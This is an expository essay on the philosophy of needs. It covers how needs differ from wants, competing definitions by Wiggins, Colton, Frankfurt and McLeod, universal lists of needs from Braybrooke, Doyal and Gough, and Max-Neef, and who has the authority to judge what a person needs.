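# Wants, Needs, and Who May Say What a Person Really Needs

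## How needs differ from wants, and three questions about them

A want is a desire or preference, whether or not satisfying it would be good for the person who has it. A need is something a person must have to reach a goal or avoid harm. The two often coincide. For example, a hungry person usually both wants and needs a meal. They can also differ, and then somebody else may claim to know what a person needs better than the person does. Parents make this claim about children, doctors about patients, and governments about people on benefits, and sometimes they are right.

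Philosophers disagree about how useful the concept of need is. Marx wanted a future communist society to give "to each according to his needs", and some moral philosophers hold that nobody can understand moral obligation without the concept. Others, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Needs in Moral and Political Philosophy*, regard it as spurious, or fear that a state that undertakes to meet needs will keep expanding at the expense of individual freedom. Orthodox welfare economics mostly does without the concept. Its first principle, according to Gough (2014) in *Climate Change and Sustainable Welfare*, is that individuals are the best judges of their own interests, which leaves economists with little to count except preferences.

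### Why wanting and needing come apart

In *What's the difference between wants and needs?*, Smith (2009) notes that a person may badly want an iPhone without needing one, since nothing in their life will go wrong without it. A child needs zinc in her diet to stay healthy but doesn't want it, because she has never heard of it. Smith adds that someone with anorexia may know she needs a full diet and still not want to eat. Ignorance therefore explains only some cases in which people don't want what they need.

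Wants and needs can differ because a want depends on how the person thinks of its object, while a need depends on what would happen without it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Intensional Transitive Verbs* describes a thirsty man who knows that water would relieve his thirst but thinks H2O is something people use to poison rats. He wants water but not H2O, although they are the same substance. He needs H2O whatever he believes about it. Some philosophers of language would reply that he does want H2O and merely wouldn't put it that way. Even so, his beliefs affect which glass he reaches for but have no effect on his dehydration.

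Gough makes the same contrast with pop music. A person's preference for Bowie over the Beatles depends on their beliefs and attitudes, but their need for clean water depends on human physiology and the water's effects on the body. A diabetic can need insulin without knowing that it exists. Things without minds can have needs too. *Knowledge of Need* (McLeod, 2011) mentions a plant's need for sunlight, and plants presumably don't have wants.

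Needs can still change over time. Smith was writing about the iPhone in 2009. Where an employer now posts shifts only through an app, or the last bank branch in town has closed, something may well go wrong for a person without a phone. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists Internet access, refrigeration and central heating as things people once considered wants and now widely consider needs. The phone example suggests that such things become needs because the world changes, and with it the consequences of going without them. A sceptic can draw a more drastic conclusion from the list, that a need is only a desire whose satisfaction society has come to expect.

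### Kinds of need

An instrumental need is something a person must have to achieve a goal they happen to have, as a smoker needs a match. A categorical need is something a person must have to avoid harm, whatever their goals are. Philosophers usually introduce the contrast with a pair of examples like the one in Fletcher's *Needing and Necessity*, where Hillary needs water and also needs 2,383 delegates to win the nomination. If she drops out of the race, she no longer needs the delegates but still needs water.

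A rough test is to ask "what for?" If Mary needs a hat, the question is sensible and the answer (to avoid sunburn) is informative. If the baby needs its diaper changed, the question is bizarre to anyone who knows what babies and diapers are. The test is only rough because repeatedly asking "what for?" can lead from a trivial errand to something grave. In *The Philosophy of Need*, Brandon needs a bulb-holder to fix a lamp, needs the lamp to have light cheaply, and needs to save money for the sake of the family. The questions run out somewhere around there. Brandon and Fletcher both doubt that "need" has two separate senses, but one can share that doubt and still distinguish a need like Mary's from one like the baby's.

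Many writers say "absolute" or "fundamental" instead of "categorical." Colton (2023), in *To Have a Need*, calls the two kinds goal needs and welfare needs, and counts a toothbrush and a friend among the welfare needs, so the harm of going without can be much milder than death or disease. A person can need the same thing in both ways, as when Colton has a goal that requires making breakfast and will also be worse off without breakfast. A categorical need doesn't have to be shared by everyone. Few people need kidney dialysis, one of McLeod's examples, but those few need it whatever their goals are.

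Many everyday quarrels come from switching between the two kinds of need. Brandon, adapting an example from the philosopher David Wiggins, imagines that Mary needs $200 to buy a dress but does not need the dress. It is then true both that she needs $200 for the dress and that she doesn't need $200. Mary and a sceptical parent could argue at length, each sincerely asserting one of these claims.

People also confuse a general need with the particular things that meet it, called satisfiers. Rice and bread, for example, are satisfiers of the need for food. McLeod notes that people use the noun "need" both for the needing and for the thing that would satisfy it. Two people may agree that a man needs to get to work but disagree about whether he needs a car.

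*Development and Human Needs*, an influential treatment of this distinction by Max-Neef, Elizalde and Hopenhayn, draws the line at a more general level, treating food as a satisfier and subsistence as the underlying need. Where the line falls depends on how general a description one begins with, and the choice matters little as long as both sides of a conversation use the same one. The paper's more practical point is that satisfiers and needs do not correspond one to one. A mother who breastfeeds meets her baby's needs for subsistence, protection, affection and identity at the same time, whereas a more mechanical way of feeding might meet only the need for subsistence. Anyone who replaces one satisfier with another should therefore check which other needs the old one met.

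Needs also differ in timing. People have a standing need for sleep all their lives, even just after waking from a good night. They have a present need for it only when they will suffer unless they sleep now, as after two nights awake. Philosophers usually call these dispositional and occurrent needs. The timing affects what other people ought to do. A guest who has just got up still has a standing need for sleep, but that gives nobody a reason to offer them a bed.

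### Why the label matters

A claim of need usually gives other people a stronger reason to act than a claim of desire. If John has a migraine and needs a painkiller, someone who has painkillers has a reason to give him one. If he would merely like the last biscuit, the reason to give it to him is much weaker. The philosopher Henry Shue, quoted by Gough, complains that standard economic analysis loses this difference. It treats an epicure's wish for more seasoning and a starving child's wish for water as preferences that differ only in how much money each person can spend on them.

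The extra force belongs to categorical needs. In an example from Shaw's *The Necessity of 'Need'* (2023), Tom does need a gun to carry out his murderous aims, but that gives nobody a moral reason to find him one. Categorical needs also vary in strength, since a person about to die has a stronger claim than a person facing a minor injury. Brian Barry, a political philosopher, went further and argued that the word "need" adds nothing, because all the weight comes from the end the need serves, such as health. Accepting his view would change the theory more than the practice, because health would still be a weightier end than seasoning.

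Because the word "need" carries this force, people have a motive to use it for things they merely want. Brandon discusses planners who announce that a country needs more motorways. As a claim about survival, this is hardly believable. The planners more likely mean that people cannot keep living as they do now without more motorways, which may be true but is far less alarming. Leaving the purpose unstated lets the listener imagine a graver one. The obvious remedy is to ask the planners what the motorways are for.

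### The standard, knowledge and authority questions

Suppose Ruth wants to borrow £600 from her friend Daniel, and Daniel thinks she needs a budget. They may disagree less than it appears. If the rent is due on Friday, Ruth has a present need for money. If she runs short every month, she has a standing need for some way of managing it. She could need both the loan and the budget. But suppose Daniel insists that she needs the budget and not the loan.

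The standard question is what makes it true that a person needs something. Daniel might say that Ruth will lose her flat without a budget, that she plans to be out of debt by summer and cannot manage it otherwise, or that she would want a budget if she looked at her bank statements with a clear head. These answers can lead to different conclusions about whether she needs one. If her parents would never let her lose the flat and she has no plans about her debts, the first two answers give her no need for a budget, but Daniel could still maintain that she would want one if she were clear-headed.

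Now suppose Ruth and Daniel agree on a standard: Ruth needs whatever will keep her housed. They still don't know whether she is heading for eviction, or whether a budget would prevent it. The knowledge question is who is in a position to find out what a person needs. Daniel has watched Ruth spend for years and may see a pattern that she misses, while Ruth knows that this month's shortfall came from a vet's bill. McLeod thinks that the person reporting a need is normally the better authority in everyday matters, but that an onlooker can know of a need that the person has never suspected, or even denies.

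The final question, about authority, is who has the right to decide what is done about a person's needs. It remains open even if Ruth does need a budget, by a standard she accepts, and Daniel knows this while she does not. Daniel may refuse the loan because the money is his, but Ruth's mistake about the budget does not give him the right to take her bank card and hand her cash on Fridays. Authority can also exist without knowledge. A court might appoint a guardian to run Ruth's finances, and the guardian could have the legal right to decide and still be wrong about what she needs.

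The philosopher James Griffin gives a similar case, retold in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy. A group of scholars must choose between exercise equipment, which would benefit their health, and an extension to their library, which they want more. One can say that they need the equipment and only want the extension. But Griffin finds it odd to suppose that anyone is obliged to provide the equipment rather than the extension, since the scholars' own wellbeing is at stake and they should be the ones to weigh it.

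Writers on the subject do not always keep these questions apart. Max-Neef and colleagues ask, "What are those fundamental human needs, and/or who decides what they are?" The "and/or" blurs the difference between what people need and who has the right to say so, yet a perfectly fair committee could still leave a need off its list. The confusion can come from decent motives. Some philosophers hold that people know their needs by feeling them, and McLeod suspects that part of the appeal is political, because if patients could feel their own needs, they would be the best judges of them and doctors would have less excuse to overrule them. McLeod answers that this is a reason to want the view to be true, not evidence that it is. Even without that view, patients can have the final say over operations on their own bodies while knowing less than the surgeon about what those operations will do.

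Arguments about authority also rely on the terms autonomy and paternalism. Autonomy is a person's capacity, or right, to direct their life by their own values and decisions. Paternalism is interfering with a person's choices without their consent, for their own good. It comes in milder and harsher forms, and Daniel would be practising one of the harsher ones if he took Ruth's bank card. In the theory of need that Gough developed with Len Doyal, autonomy is itself a basic need, alongside physical health. If they are right, Daniel cannot treat Ruth's freedom as separate from her needs. Taking her card to protect her home would deprive her of one thing she needs in order to secure another.

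## What it is to need something

Most philosophical accounts of need are versions of the idea that a person needs whatever they must have to avoid harm. Philosophers disagree about what "must have" and "harm" mean, and about whether talk of need adds anything to talk of harm.

### Does only the purpose matter?

Brian Barry argued that the word "need" adds nothing, because "A needs X" is always short for "A needs X in order to Y". If Mary needs a hat in order to avoid sunburn, whether anyone has a reason to find her one depends on what they think of avoiding sunburn. Barry allowed that people often leave Y unsaid because it is obvious, as when a patient needs a drug for their health. He thought this changed nothing, because "the only interesting questions arise in connection with the ends" (quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy).

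David Wiggins replied that "need" has two senses, and that in one of them, the categorical sense, the purpose of avoiding harm is part of the word's meaning. To say in this sense that a baby needs water is to say that the baby will come to harm without it. Someone who then asks what further purpose avoiding harm serves has misunderstood the claim, which doesn't depend on one.

Few philosophers now accept that "need" has two senses. Fletcher compares it with "must", which has the same meaning in "John must tell the truth" and "what goes up must come down". In both sentences, it means that something holds in every possibility that fits a certain standard. Context supplies the standard, which is morality in the first sentence and the laws of nature in the second. If "need" works the same way, avoiding harm is just one of the standards that context can supply.

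Shaw defends part of Wiggins's claim with facts about English usage. An evil king who has ordered Tom's execution can truly say that Tom needs to be executed, but not that Tom has a need to be executed. Similarly, we can say that noise needs to stay below 80 decibels, but not that noise has needs. Shaw concludes that when we say someone "has a need", we mean that something is necessary by a standard that originates with that person. On this view, listeners give priority to the person's welfare unless something else stands out, so welfare is a strong default rather than a separate meaning.

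None of this quite answers Barry, who could accept any of these accounts of the word. In *Two Philosophies of Needs*, McLeod (2015) disputes the idea that every need depends on somebody's purpose. A weed in a ruined house needs light to grow, though neither the weed nor anyone else has its growth as a goal. People need oxygen to breathe whether or not they want to breathe. They also can't form any goals until certain biological needs are met, so those needs can't depend on their goals. This seems right, but Barry could say "outcome" instead of "purpose" and still insist that a need's importance comes entirely from the outcome.

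McLeod, Shaw and Tanyi (2025), in *Needs, harms, and liberalism*, hold that meeting a need matters because A, the being who has the need, matters, and not because Y does. But Mary matters just as much when she would like more salt on her chips as when she needs insulin. The insulin is more pressing because of what will happen to her without it. To that extent Barry is right. It doesn't follow that the concept of need is spurious, since to say that Mary needs insulin is to say both that harm is at stake and that insulin is required to prevent it. Fletcher's position is similar. He holds that claims of need are perfectly respectable but express nothing that one couldn't express by talking about harm and wellbeing.

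### Wiggins's test

Wiggins also tried to say exactly what "must have" means. His analysis comes to this:

*A person needs X if every realistic future in which the person is unharmed is one in which the person has X, and there is at least one such future.*

To apply it, we start with the world as it is now, including its history and its laws of nature, and consider the ways it could go on from here. We discard futures that are not economically, technologically or politically realistic, and those that involve morally unacceptable acts. Colton explains that a person needs money to buy shoes partly because stealing them doesn't count as an option. The person needs X if there is at least one remaining future in which they are unharmed at some particular later time, and they have X in all such futures. If we didn't require at least one, someone whom nothing could save would need everything, because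 there would be no unharmed future in which anything was missing.

A woman with type 1 diabetes needs insulin because her body makes little or none, and there is no realistic future in which she stays well without injecting it. A cure by next week would let her do so, but it isn't realistic. She might also say she needs a particular brand. If her pharmacy also sells an equivalent, there is a realistic future in which she takes that and stays well, so she doesn't need the brand. But she does need it if she is allergic to an ingredient in every other brand.

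Needs that pass this test can still differ in weight, and Wiggins proposed several scales for comparing them. Badness is how grave the harm would be. Urgency is how soon somebody must act to prevent it. High blood pressure can do grave damage but usually leaves time to act, while a full bladder is urgent but rarely grave. Entrenchment is how hard it would be to change things so that the person no longer had the need. Substitutability is how far something else would do instead. A commuter who will lose his job without a car has a fairly serious need for one, but a new bus route would end that need, and in the meantime lifts from a neighbour might do.

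Wiggins calls a need vital when going without would cause grave harm, the need is entrenched, and hardly anything could serve as a substitute. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he held that these are the needs that matter morally. A diabetic's need for insulin is vital even when her fridge is full of it and the need is not urgent.

### Counterexamples

Colton agrees that needs have to do with harm but argues that Wiggins's test picks out the wrong things. Suppose you wake at sunset in the desert in shorts and a T-shirt, with a dangerously cold night coming. You would say you need a campfire, or warm clothes, or a dune buggy to drive to safety. By Wiggins's test you need none of these, because for each one there is an equally conceivable future in which one of the others saves you. By that test, you need only something that will keep you warm or take you to safety.

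A defender of Wiggins could accept this result and say that the real need is for warmth or escape, and the campfire is only a satisfier. But that makes most ordinary claims of need false, including the diabetic's claim to need this vial when another might have been on the shelf.

Dental appointments are a worse problem for Wiggins. Someone with a painful preventive appointment tomorrow will be unharmed tomorrow only if they skip it. The test requires only that there be *some* later time at which the person will be unharmed only if they have X, so it implies that they need to skip the appointment, although nearly everyone would say the opposite.

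The test also counts things as needs even when they make no difference to anybody. Every animal born a thousand years from now will necessarily be identical to itself. This is true in all possible futures, including all those in which a person is unharmed, so by the test everyone needs it. Fletcher tolerates the same result for a similar account, arguing that "Hillary needs 2+2=4" is true but weird to assert. Colton objects that meeting a need should always make things better in some way, but meeting this one can't make anything better.

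Another case concerns which futures count as realistic. A man must turn a key by noon to stop a bomb, but the key is too far away to reach him in time. To say that he needs to turn it, we have to count a future in which the key arrives in time as realistic, even though that is impossible. But then it seems just as fair to include a future in which the bomb fails on its own, and in that future he is fine without the key.

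### What would happen without it

Colton's remedy is to compare just two futures, one where the person has the thing and one where they don't, instead of surveying all the realistic ones. A person needs something if having it would make some period of their life less unsatisfactory and would also make the rest of their life better in total. "Unsatisfactory" here means below the level, wherever it lies, at which needs stop.

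The requirement of an overall gain excludes skipping the dentist, which would improve tomorrow but make the following months worse by more. It also excludes getting drunk to forget one's troubles. The requirement about unsatisfactory periods excludes luxuries on a day that is already going well. A painkiller that only dulls a bad pain still counts as a need, even if the patient remains miserable. Colton considered a simpler rule, that people need whatever keeps the rest of their lives from being unsatisfactory on average, but rejected it because nobody with good prospects would then need an aspirin for an hour's headache.

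The change matters in practice. Suppose the pharmacy has one brand of insulin left, and it could realistically have arranged to get another brand but won't. The diabetic doesn't need the brand on the shelf by Wiggins's test, because she *could* manage without it, but she does by Colton's, because without it she *would* have no insulin. Ruth's loan raises the same issue. If Daniel tells her that she doesn't need £600 because she could ask her landlord to wait, he may be right about what is possible but still not help her, because what matters to her is whether the landlord would agree.

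The comparison also has some odd results. It implies that someone who needs a hammer and a nail to mend a chair, but has no hammer and no prospect of getting one, does not need a nail. Colton accepts this because the nail alone would be worthless. The parallel case of passengers on a falling plane is more persuasive. They may need to put on parachutes and jump, but if there are no parachutes on board, it would be grotesque to conclude that they need to jump.

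Precautions such as seatbelts and vaccines require a further change. Most car journeys end safely with or without a belt, so a passenger would usually be no worse off without one. Colton therefore replaces the value of a person's life with its expected value. The expected value of a period is the sum of the values of the ways it might go, each multiplied by its chance. A person needs a precaution if it is highly probable that, when the time for it comes, it would raise the expected value of the person's future as a whole and make the expected value of some period less unsatisfactory.

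Colton's own example is a bomb with a 70 per cent chance of going off soon. Suppose a good week is worth 7, a week with an explosion is worth 0, and the line between satisfactory and unsatisfactory is at 5. Going near the bomb gives the week an expected value of 0.3 × 7, or 2.1, which is below the line. Staying away gives it an expected value of 7, which is above it. So people need to stay away, even though those who go near have a 30 per cent chance of being fine.

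Read literally, Colton's definition implies that a passenger who otherwise has only good weeks ahead doesn't need a seatbelt. Suppose that riding without one brings a 1 in 10,000 chance of a terrible week. The expected value of the week is then 6.9993, still well above 5. We could repair the definition by counting the expected *shortfall* below that line, which is 0.0005 without the belt and zero with it (if the belt prevents all the harm). The passenger then needs the belt, but by the same measure everyone needs almost any easy precaution against a remote danger, and it is more informative to give the size of the risk than to say that someone needs the precaution.

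An employee has a moderate chance of being sent in two weeks to a country with an epidemic, and the vaccine takes two weeks to work. According to Colton, she needs the vaccination now, just in case, but she does not yet need to be immune in two weeks, because she may well stay at home.

Chance is also different from ignorance. Suppose you drink one of two cups of water and then learn that one of them contained a deadly poison, but not which one. You would think you needed an antidote. Colton holds that if your cup was clean, you needed the antidote only relative to your goal of improving your odds, not for your welfare. A doctor who gives you the antidote has acted sensibly in either case, because there can be good evidence that someone needs something even when they don't.

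### How well a life must go

Wiggins's test requires a standard of harm, and Colton's definition requires a line between satisfactory and unsatisfactory lives. If that line is set at bare survival, a person in constant pain who will live to ninety doesn't need relief, and if it is set at bliss, hardly anyone's needs are ever met.

The philosopher Elizabeth Anscombe tied needs to flourishing. David Miller, a political theorist, sets a lower threshold. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he holds that people suffer harm when they can't live a minimally decent life in their own society. On this view everyone needs food, but literacy is a need only in some societies, including every technologically advanced one. Colton favours the level at which people would ordinarily say that a life is going well, and cites how they talk. If a friend calls her life "minimally decent", nobody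 replies that they are glad things are going well. People also ask what someone they care about needs when they hear that she isn't doing well, but not when they hear that she is. This evidence is rather weak, since friends might ask out of affection without any view about where the threshold for needs lies. Colton grants that intuitions vary and allows for other thresholds in the definition.

Fletcher doubts that any fixed line will work. In his example, Felipe is flourishing until he falls ill. Without a transplant he will have long periods of moderate pain, enjoy life much less and be less able to pursue his projects, but he will neither die nor lose his capacity to act. He seems to need the transplant, though he would stay above any minimal line without it. Fletcher finds it more promising to set the line at each person's present level of wellbeing, so that people need whatever keeps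 them from dropping below it.

Felipe's case seems to be a stronger objection to low lines than to fixed ones. He needs the transplant by Colton's line, assuming his life would stop going well without it. A moving line also gives badly wrong results for people who start at the bottom. A child who has always been malnourished does not drop below her present level by staying malnourished, but she needs food as much as anyone does.

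Choosing where to draw the line for need is partly a value judgment, which is easy to miss because claims of need sound factual. Suppose everyone agrees that without surgery, a man of seventy with a worn hip will live just as long and get to the shops with a stick, but will sleep badly and give up his allotment. He doesn't need the operation to survive, and perhaps not for a minimally decent life, but he probably does need it if needs extend to a life that is going well. Medical evidence can't settle which of these lines is right. A surgeon who tells him that he doesn't need the operation yet is combining a medical forecast about the hip with a non-medical opinion about how much pain and loss a man of seventy should put up with.

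Some claims of need are still matters of fact. The diabetic needs insulin wherever people draw the line, and once they have agreed on a line, whether someone will fall below it is also a question of fact. Miller's approach lets us investigate more of the matter, because we can find out what a society regards as decent. But whether those norms should decide what people need is a further judgment, and some societies expect very little for some of their members.

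McLeod and colleagues deny that need is a value concept. They point out that one can know what an organism needs to survive without thinking that its life would be good. That is true, but most arguments about what somebody really needs are not about survival. McLeod and colleagues also accept that norms play a larger part as one moves from the needs of humans as animals to their needs as citizens.

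### Needs that rest on desires

The philosopher Harry Frankfurt asked which needs deserve more weight than desires, since he didn't think all of them do. In *Necessity and desire* (1984), he noted that people often sensibly give up something they need, even very badly, for something they merely want. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he sorted needs into three classes by how they relate to desire.

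Free volitional needs depend on a desire that the person could give up. For example, Mary's need for $200 to buy a dress gives her no more claim on other people than her desire for the dress does. Constrained volitional needs depend on a desire that the person cannot get rid of, such as an addiction. Non-volitional needs, such as a sick person's need for medicine, don't depend on a desire. Frankfurt held that going without causes harm only when the need is constrained or non-volitional, and that only such needs have the moral force people associate with the word "need".

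Addiction is a good test of this scheme. A man in heroin withdrawal is suffering and can't shed his craving by deciding to. Frankfurt is surely right that this gives other people a reason to help him that Mary's disappointment does not. Whether he needs heroin is less clear. If a clinic can give him methadone, a substitute opioid, then by Wiggins's test he doesn't, because he has a realistic future in which he avoids harm without heroin. By Colton's definition, a dose that improves today but prolongs the addiction probably isn't a need either, because it brings no overall gain. On either account he needs relief, and heroin is at most one satisfier, probably a bad one. But sudden withdrawal from alcohol can kill, so a heavy drinker with no medical help in reach may, for the moment, need a drink.

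Shaw observes that a doctor could truly say that the heroin addict has a need to inject, but not that he needs to inject. In ordinary speech, "has a need" refers to the overpowering desire, while "needs to" refers to the medical advice. Two people could therefore disagree about this patient and both be speaking correctly.

An example from McLeod suggests that it doesn't matter that the man chose to take heroin in the first place. Someone who deliberately swallows a poisonous pill, even as an experiment and wanting to need the antidote, now needs it whatever they want. How a need came about doesn't determine whether it still depends on a desire.

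The boundary of Frankfurt's class of constrained needs is unclear, though. In another of Shaw's cases, Tom dislikes his nose and is considering risky cosmetic surgery. It sounds wrong to say that he has a need for it. If the dislike has been an obsession for years, it begins to sound right, although nothing about the surgery has changed. It seems better to say that the obsession is harming Tom and that he needs to be free of the distress, which either surgery or losing the obsession might achieve. If his obsession did give him a need for the surgery itself, people could acquire needs by wanting things strongly enough.

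### Is the definition circular?

If to need something is to require it to avoid harm, then what people need depends on what harm is. If harm is then defined as going without what one needs, the definition is circular, because people need whatever they must have to avoid going without what they need.

Wiggins avoids the circle mostly by not saying exactly what harm is. Colton instead starts with how well a person's life is going and explains the harm of unmet needs in those terms. This does avoid the circle, but it makes the definition depend on a separate theory of what makes a life go well. If a good life consisted in getting what one wants, needs would depend on wants.

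McLeod and colleagues reverse the order and explain harm in terms of need. They describe categorical needs, which they call absolute, as needs that a creature has no power to give up. A hunger striker, for example, can't stop needing the food they refuse. Living things also have powers for meeting their needs, such as a jaguar's ability to hunt. On their account, someone harms a creature by causing or prolonging either damage to it that blocks or weakens such a power, or surroundings that interfere with the power's development or full use. For human beings, they add interference with the capacities to judge what is just and to form a conception of a good life. A brief, mild pain may be bad without being a harm. Merely being offended isn't a harm either, which matters to them because they want to stop people from stretching the word "harm" to justify coercion.

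McLeod and colleagues' account isn't circular, because they don't go on to define need as what prevents harm. But it is still hard to say what makes something a need. They say a creature necessarily depends on what it needs, and one can still ask, following Barry, what it depends on the thing *for*. The obvious answers, survival and health, don't fit every case. A jaguar in a well-run zoo probably eats more regularly than a wild one, yet McLeod and colleagues hold that captivity typically harms it because it can't use the full range of its powers. Regular meals should make up for the loss of hunting if hunting matters only as a way to get meat. If it matters for its own sake, somebody has judged that hunting is part of a good life for a jaguar. They do refer to the jaguar's "most axiologically significant" capacities, meaning those that matter most in terms of value.

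So choosing which powers count also requires a value judgment. The same choice arises for people. An old man who moves into a care home may eat far better than when he cooked for himself, but he no longer has a kitchen to use. Whether he has lost something he needs depends on how much cooking his own dinner matters in a life like his, which we can't learn from his weight chart.

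## Lists of needs that all people are said to share

If a researcher asked people what they need, the answers would have little in common. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the hypothetical example of members of a Bedouin tribe who name camels, swords and good copies of the Koran, and young New Yorkers who name mass transit and good Internet access. Philosophers who want one list for everybody therefore start with something that any human life involves, rather than with a survey, and work out what people must have to do it.

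In *Basic needs in normative contexts*, Pölzler (2021) finds broad agreement on what makes a need basic. Going without must do serious harm, at least in the long run, and there must be practically no other way to avoid that harm. These conditions are close to those for Wiggins's vital needs. Most theorists add that someone can have a basic need for education even if neither she nor anyone in her culture thinks so. Pölzler warns that a list of plausible items isn't enough without an explanation of why they belong on it.

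The most famous list, the psychologist Abraham Maslow's hierarchy, ranks needs by the order in which people are driven to pursue them, with food and safety first and self-actualization last. Later psychologists have challenged it as a theory of motivation. A list of drives would also leave out some needs, because people can lack any drive towards something they must have. Smith's child, for example, needs zinc but has never heard of it.

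### Four roles, or any form of life

The philosopher David Braybrooke started from the four social roles of citizen, parent, householder and worker. On his test, something is a basic need if a person who lacked it could not carry out these roles. He went through several existing lists and kept what people require over a lifetime to fill the roles or to have a genuine choice about taking them up. His list includes food, water, exercise, rest and an environment that supports life, as well as companionship, education, social acceptance, sexual activity, recreation and freedom from harassment.

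The test justifies including less obvious items, such as freedom from constant fear, because someone who is well fed but continually frightened may still struggle to hold down a job or speak at a public meeting. It also excludes needs that come from a person's own projects. A violinist needs a violin, but people can vote, work and bring up children without one. Braybrooke called needs like the violinist's "adventitious" and the widely shared ones "course-of-life needs".

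What counts as a need here depends on which roles are chosen. It would be odd to tell a celibate monk that he needs sexual activity for a role he has vowed never to take up. Braybrooke can answer that the monk should at least have had the choice. This answer doesn't help with a woman whose disability rules out paid work and parenthood whatever she is given. Food won't enable her to fill all four roles, but she needs it as much as anyone.

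Len Doyal and Ian Gough tried to identify needs that don't depend on a person's particular role. They asked what people must have to take part, without serious impairment, in *any* form of life. Roughly, they argue that people's goals differ, but pursuing any goal requires acting, and acting requires a body that works well enough and a mind that can deliberate and choose. A monk and a stockbroker both need these, and so does a rebel who rejects everything her society stands for, because rejecting it is also an action. Doyal and Gough therefore identify two basic needs: physical health, and autonomy in the sense of a mind capable of making such choices.

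A list of two basic needs is too short to guide social policy, so Doyal and Gough next ask what protects health and autonomy in practice. Social scientists can investigate this, and their answers give a longer list of intermediate needs, including nutritious food and clean water, protective housing, safe work, health care, security in childhood, significant primary relationships, economic security, education, and safe birth control and childbearing. Doyal and Gough then choose statistical indicators for these needs so that governments can measure progress. Evidence can correct the intermediate list in a way that it can't correct the basic one. If research showed that an item made no difference to anyone's health or autonomy, Doyal and Gough would have to drop it, but the argument about acting would stand.

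They also had to say how much health and autonomy people need, so they described two levels. At the lower level, people can choose among the activities of their own culture and have the abilities and means to take part in them. At the higher level, they can also question that culture, work politically to change it, or leave it for another. A woman who runs a household well in a village where no woman reads may reach only the lower level.

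David Miller would treat her differently. He distinguishes basic needs, which are the conditions of a decent life in any society, from societal needs, the larger set of conditions for a decent life in a particular society. If people in her village can live decently by its norms without reading, literacy is not one of her societal needs, though it would become one if she moved to Manchester. Miller argues that this variation doesn't make needs less objective. He seems right, since an illiterate person in Manchester will have trouble with forms and job applications whatever anyone thinks of literacy. But Doyal and Gough's higher level gives the village woman a need that Miller's account doesn't, and it is the more useful standard for anyone who suspects that the village's norms are the problem.

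### Max-Neef's table

Max-Neef and colleagues wrote for community development in Latin America and wanted something that local groups could use themselves. They name nine needs, which they take to be the same in all cultures and periods: subsistence, protection, affection, understanding, participation, idleness, creation, identity and freedom. Apart from subsistence, none ranks above the others. What changes between cultures is how people meet them, so the needs form the rows of a table and the columns hold four kinds of satisfier. Three of the rows contain entries like these:

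| Need | Being (qualities) | Having (things and institutions) | Doing (actions) | Interacting (settings) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Subsistence | physical and mental health | food, shelter, work | eating, resting, working | living environment |
| Protection | care, adaptability | savings, insurance, health systems | planning, preventing, helping | dwelling, social environment |
| Idleness | curiosity, sense of humour | games, shows, clubs | daydreaming, relaxing | privacy, free time |

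The entries are only examples, and different groups are supposed to fill in the table for themselves and may do so very differently.

The nine rows are less well argued for than Doyal and Gough's two needs, and it is hard to say why idleness gets a row and worship doesn't. The classification of satisfiers that go wrong is more useful. An arms race is supposed to provide protection but in the long run destroys it. Status symbols meet the need for identity for a while but make it harder to meet later. An overprotective upbringing protects a child so much that the needs for understanding and freedom go unmet. With these categories, a group can criticize how its society meets a need without questioning the need itself.

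### Soper's dilemma

The philosopher Kate Soper, reviewing Doyal and Gough's book, described a dilemma for every such list. A more specific theory of need is more useful to a government, but it is also more likely to present one culture's idea of the good as human nature. Aristotle wrote that whatever life or the good cannot do without is necessary. Even a committed relativist can accept this, because it leaves open what anyone should provide. Soper suggested that if Aristotle had gone into detail, he might well have distinguished the good meat, wine and leisure that male citizens "need" from the needs of women and slaves.

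Soper admired the book for facing the dilemma. She did not side with the relativists, and thought that warnings against cultural imperialism were convenient for people who would rather ignore other people's deprivation. But she doubted that a theory of needs could be as specific as Doyal and Gough's without running into problems. They had compared national statistics, found that Sweden did best on average, and made its level of welfare the standard for everyone.

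Doyal granted in reply that self-proclaimed authorities have long used the word "need" to justify their power. But he argued that people who reject universal needs, usually in the name of cultural pluralism, must explain why pluralism is better than dictatorship. Presumably it is better because it lets human beings flourish. Doyal argued that this defence is circular without a universal theory of need that specifies what flourishing involves. He added that a thorough relativist cannot explain what is wrong when a culture seriously harms its own vulnerable members in the name of cultural purity.

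This is a good argument against relativism, but Soper wasn't a relativist, and it mostly doesn't resolve her dilemma. It shows that critics need some universal standard, but not that the standard can be detailed. Doyal and Gough's distinction between needs and satisfiers is a better answer to her. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that everyone needs protection from environmental hazards, but that sensible precautions for the Inuit differ from those in places with mosquito-borne disease. An official who sends bed nets to those places but not to the Inuit is being very specific without imposing a culture on anybody, because the details come from facts about mosquitoes.

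So the dilemma applies to some items much more than to others. If the indicator is deaths in childbirth, using the best-performing country as the standard only shows how many deaths are avoidable. But to define "appropriate" education, somebody has to decide what children should learn and in which language, and they can't work that out from medical statistics. For items like this, Braybrooke, like Doyal and Gough, wants the people concerned to take part in the decision.

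### Should needs come before wants?

Even a correct list of needs wouldn't show that needs should always come first. Griffin argued that well-informed wants can outweigh needs, using the example of scholars who would rather have a library extension than the exercise equipment they need.

A defender of needs could reply that even if health is a basic need, exercise equipment is only a satisfier, and the scholars could go for a walk. Suppose instead that the money could replace the lead pipes that carry their drinking water. Most people would then say that choosing the library was a mistake. But it would be a mistake mainly because the lead will harm the scholars more than the books will benefit them. If one of them has a year to live and would rather have the library to finish a book, it doesn't help much to insist that clean water is a need.

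Ranking needs above wants is more plausible when the need and the want belong to different people. A donor who can pay for either the scholars' extension or clean water in a nearby village has a strong reason to choose the water, however much the scholars want the extension. Even here, Pölzler favours a weak priority in many contexts. If basic needs always came first, a state would have to spend millions on one patient's rare condition before funding an art museum, however many people the museum would benefit. Lists of needs are better suited to weighing different people's claims than to deciding what a person should do with their own life.

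### Three psychological needs

Self-determination theory, associated mainly with the psychologists Edward Deci and Richard Ryan, has a shorter list that researchers can test. It holds that everyone needs autonomy, competence and relatedness. Autonomy here means acting willingly rather than under pressure. It differs from both independence and the mental competence that Doyal and Gough describe. A son who gladly takes his parents' advice about a career is acting autonomously. If he moves out only because his friends would mock him for staying, he becomes more independent but is not acting autonomously. Competence is feeling effective, and relatedness is feeling close to people who matter.

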